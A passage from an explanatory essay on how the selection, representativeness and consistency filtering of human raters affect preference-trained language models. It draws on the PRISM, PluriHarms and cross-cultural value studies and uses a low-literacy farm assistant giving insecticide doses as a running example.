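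They trained small Llama models on four versions of the data:

| Version | Raters | Pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Everyone, weighted by their chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| PRISM's own representative US subset | 230 | 9,541 |
| One panel drawn by the lottery | 145 | 5,737 |

Sana and colleagues scored the results using 75 principles from an earlier project in which about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on rules for AI. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed that principle.

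With the largest model (8 billion parameters), training on the lottery panel beat training on everyone 61.8% of the time and training on the US subset 57.6% of the time. Weighting everyone by their chance of selection beat the unweighted version only 52.0% of the time (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The versions ranked in the same order for two smaller models, and the gap between weighted and unweighted training grew with model size.

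The 52% is probably the better guide to what representation adds. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted version has the same training objective as the lottery panels do on average, so the two versions should score about the same if representation explains the whole gain. The researchers drew only one panel, and its extra lead may be luck. Repetition could also explain it. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model went through its small dataset about 20 times, compared with twice for the full set. But the panel's lead shrank only a little when its model trained for fewer steps, which makes repetition less convincing.

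Even the gain from weighting may not come entirely from representation. The weighted version also gave each rater equal influence before applying the weights, while the unweighted version gave more influence to people who had rated more answers. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US, and an AI judge assessed how well the answers fitted American principles. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters changes a model's behavior, but weaker evidence of how much a representative panel improves it.

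Like weighting, a lottery cannot represent people who are missing from the pool. Education was one of the quotas in the PRISM experiment, but the lottery could not select anyone who had never joined PRISM. Large panels also run out of people from scarce groups, so the largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 people, although nearly ten times as many were available. In the example above, a strict 20% quota with only 20 low-literacy raters would limit the panel to 100 people, and with no such raters, no panel could meet the quota.

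### What raters are for

Whether it is wrong to leave people out depends on why developers ask raters for judgments. Coyne distinguishes three reasons. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision, whether or not it is correct, gives the company a reason to act because of whom they represent. The last column of the table applies these categories to low-literacy users.

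| Role of raters | Whom to choose | Reason to include low-literacy people |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who would judge as the designers do | None, unless the designers want to know what such users need |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | They know which answers they can understand and use |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | They are part of the community |
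| Authority | A random, representative group | They are entitled to a share in the decision |

InstructGPT mostly fits the first role. Ouyang and colleagues write that the model is aligned partly to their own preferences as researchers, since they wrote the instructions and settled hard cases. They don't claim that they or their raters are the right source of preferences. Coyne says that, on this view, complaints that raters are unrepresentative are misplaced, because the method requires raters who resemble the designers.

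The best argument for having raters only apply the company's policy is accountability, because the company then can't blame them for a harmful answer. Coyne warns that a company could instead present its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while selecting and overruling them to suit itself, which would make it look as if they shared a responsibility that was still the company's.

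Anthropic's 2022 project is closer to the second role, because its researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Excluding people from that role can lose information. Coyne cites the philosophical view that people in a particular situation are often the only ones who can anticipate how a decision will harm them. A developer who wants this kind of evidence needs a wide range of raters more than a representative sample. Fifty low-literacy raters could reveal a confusing way of stating doses, even if a representative sample would include only ten.

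Authority gives the strongest claim to be included because it doesn't require special knowledge, but it is also the hardest role to create. Coyne argues that raters can have authority over a company even though they work for it, because institutions can bind themselves, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. But the company has to agree to this, and the raters have to be a random or representative group. None of the rater pools above clearly meets both conditions.

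Coyne recommends separating the questions and choosing different raters for each. Experts would judge whether a medication dose is right, a representative group would decide how a model handles political controversies, and the company would mostly decide its tone. For a farm assistant, using experts to judge doses makes sense. Leaving style mostly to the company is less convincing, because sentence length, speaking pace and units of measurement can determine how much insecticide the farmer pours. Coyne allows that raters may know users' preferences better than designers do. In this case, raters should have much more say over style than a company's ownership of its product would suggest.

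### Removing inconsistent raters

Raters sometimes contradict themselves. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a PRISM participant who scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They argue that people often rate answers without having a real opinion, and that developers should check for this before training on the ratings.

To see how such raters affect safety labels, they used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They measured how much each person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation among randomly chosen prompts. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful.

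Removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix reports that 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%.

Flipping a label doesn't necessarily correct it. The more consistent raters judged prompts to be about 13 points more harmful on average, and the study has no independent standard for telling which group was right. The consistency measure may also penalize careful raters, because two prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. A rater who gives one a 10 and the other a 90 will look inconsistent even if both ratings are sensible. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering by this measure improves reward models.

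Among 97 PluriHarms raters, education, age, income, ethnicity and politics explained almost none of the variation in how consistently people rated. This is some evidence that a filter that removes inconsistent raters wouldn't remove less educated raters more often, at least among people who can do a written task. But the analysis had no measure of language skill, so the effect on second-language raters is untested.

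Some filters would probably penalize second-language raters more than others. One of the study's consistency checks compares ratings of two prompts that mean the same thing in different words. A second-language rater may understand one wording and misread the other, and so rate them differently without having changed her opinion. A test of agreement with researchers could penalize her for the same reason. Repeating exactly the same prompt should be fairer, although she might look up a word the second time.

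A cutoff can turn a small difference between groups into a large one. In an invented example, a developer repeats 20 items and removes raters who contradict themselves on five or more. If first-language raters contradict themselves 15% of the time and second-language raters 25% of the time, the rule removes about 17% of the first group and 59% of the second. Before applying the rule, a developer should compare how many people it would remove from each language group and retest some of those people in their own language. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend letting raters answer "unsure" without a penalty, which would help anyone who didn't understand the text.

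### Whether broader raters would reduce errors

Even a representative group can choose only among the answers it sees. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people's preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, both between answers with traditional and secular values and between answers that stressed security and self-expression. The 21 models tested gave much more similar answers, and their English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

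This makes it hard for models to learn from raters who want something different. When models wrote four answers to the same prompt in the usual way, on average 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. Models fine-tuned on the more varied answers beat their original versions at expressing a chosen value about 70% to 90% of the time, compared with close to half the time for models fine-tuned on the usual answers. An AI judge picked the preferred answers, so the test shows what models could learn from varied choices but doesn't show what a particular group of people would teach them.

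A farm service could use the same method for style. If every candidate answer gives the dose in milliliters per liter, low-literacy raters can't show that they prefer capfuls. The service could ask the model for four answers that use different units and lengths, then play them aloud for the raters.

This evidence and the PRISM experiment concern values, and neither study counted wrong doses or other factual errors. A broader pool of raters probably would not reduce such errors by itself, because majority votes improve with numbers only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 11 independent raters has a 60% chance of picking the correct dose, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If the chance is 40%, perhaps because many local farmers use twice the dose on the label, that falls to about 25%. An agronomist with the label would do better than either group.

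Low-literacy raters could still help reduce the errors people make after hearing a correct answer. A rater who reads well might prefer a precise paragraph about a dose that leads many listeners to measure the wrong amount. The service could have each person listen to one answer and measure out the dose in water, instead of asking which answer they like. The better answer would be the one that led more people to measure the correct dose. This test requires no reading, politeness is less likely to affect the result, and staff can check the amount with a measuring cup.

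To test whether a broader group of raters helps, researchers could train one small model on graduates' written comparisons and another on the results of the pouring test, using the same prompts and candidate answers. They would then check both models' doses against the label and have new listeners measure them out. If the doses were equally accurate but listeners poured the right amount more often with the second model's answers, the broader group of raters would have reduced users' mistakes.
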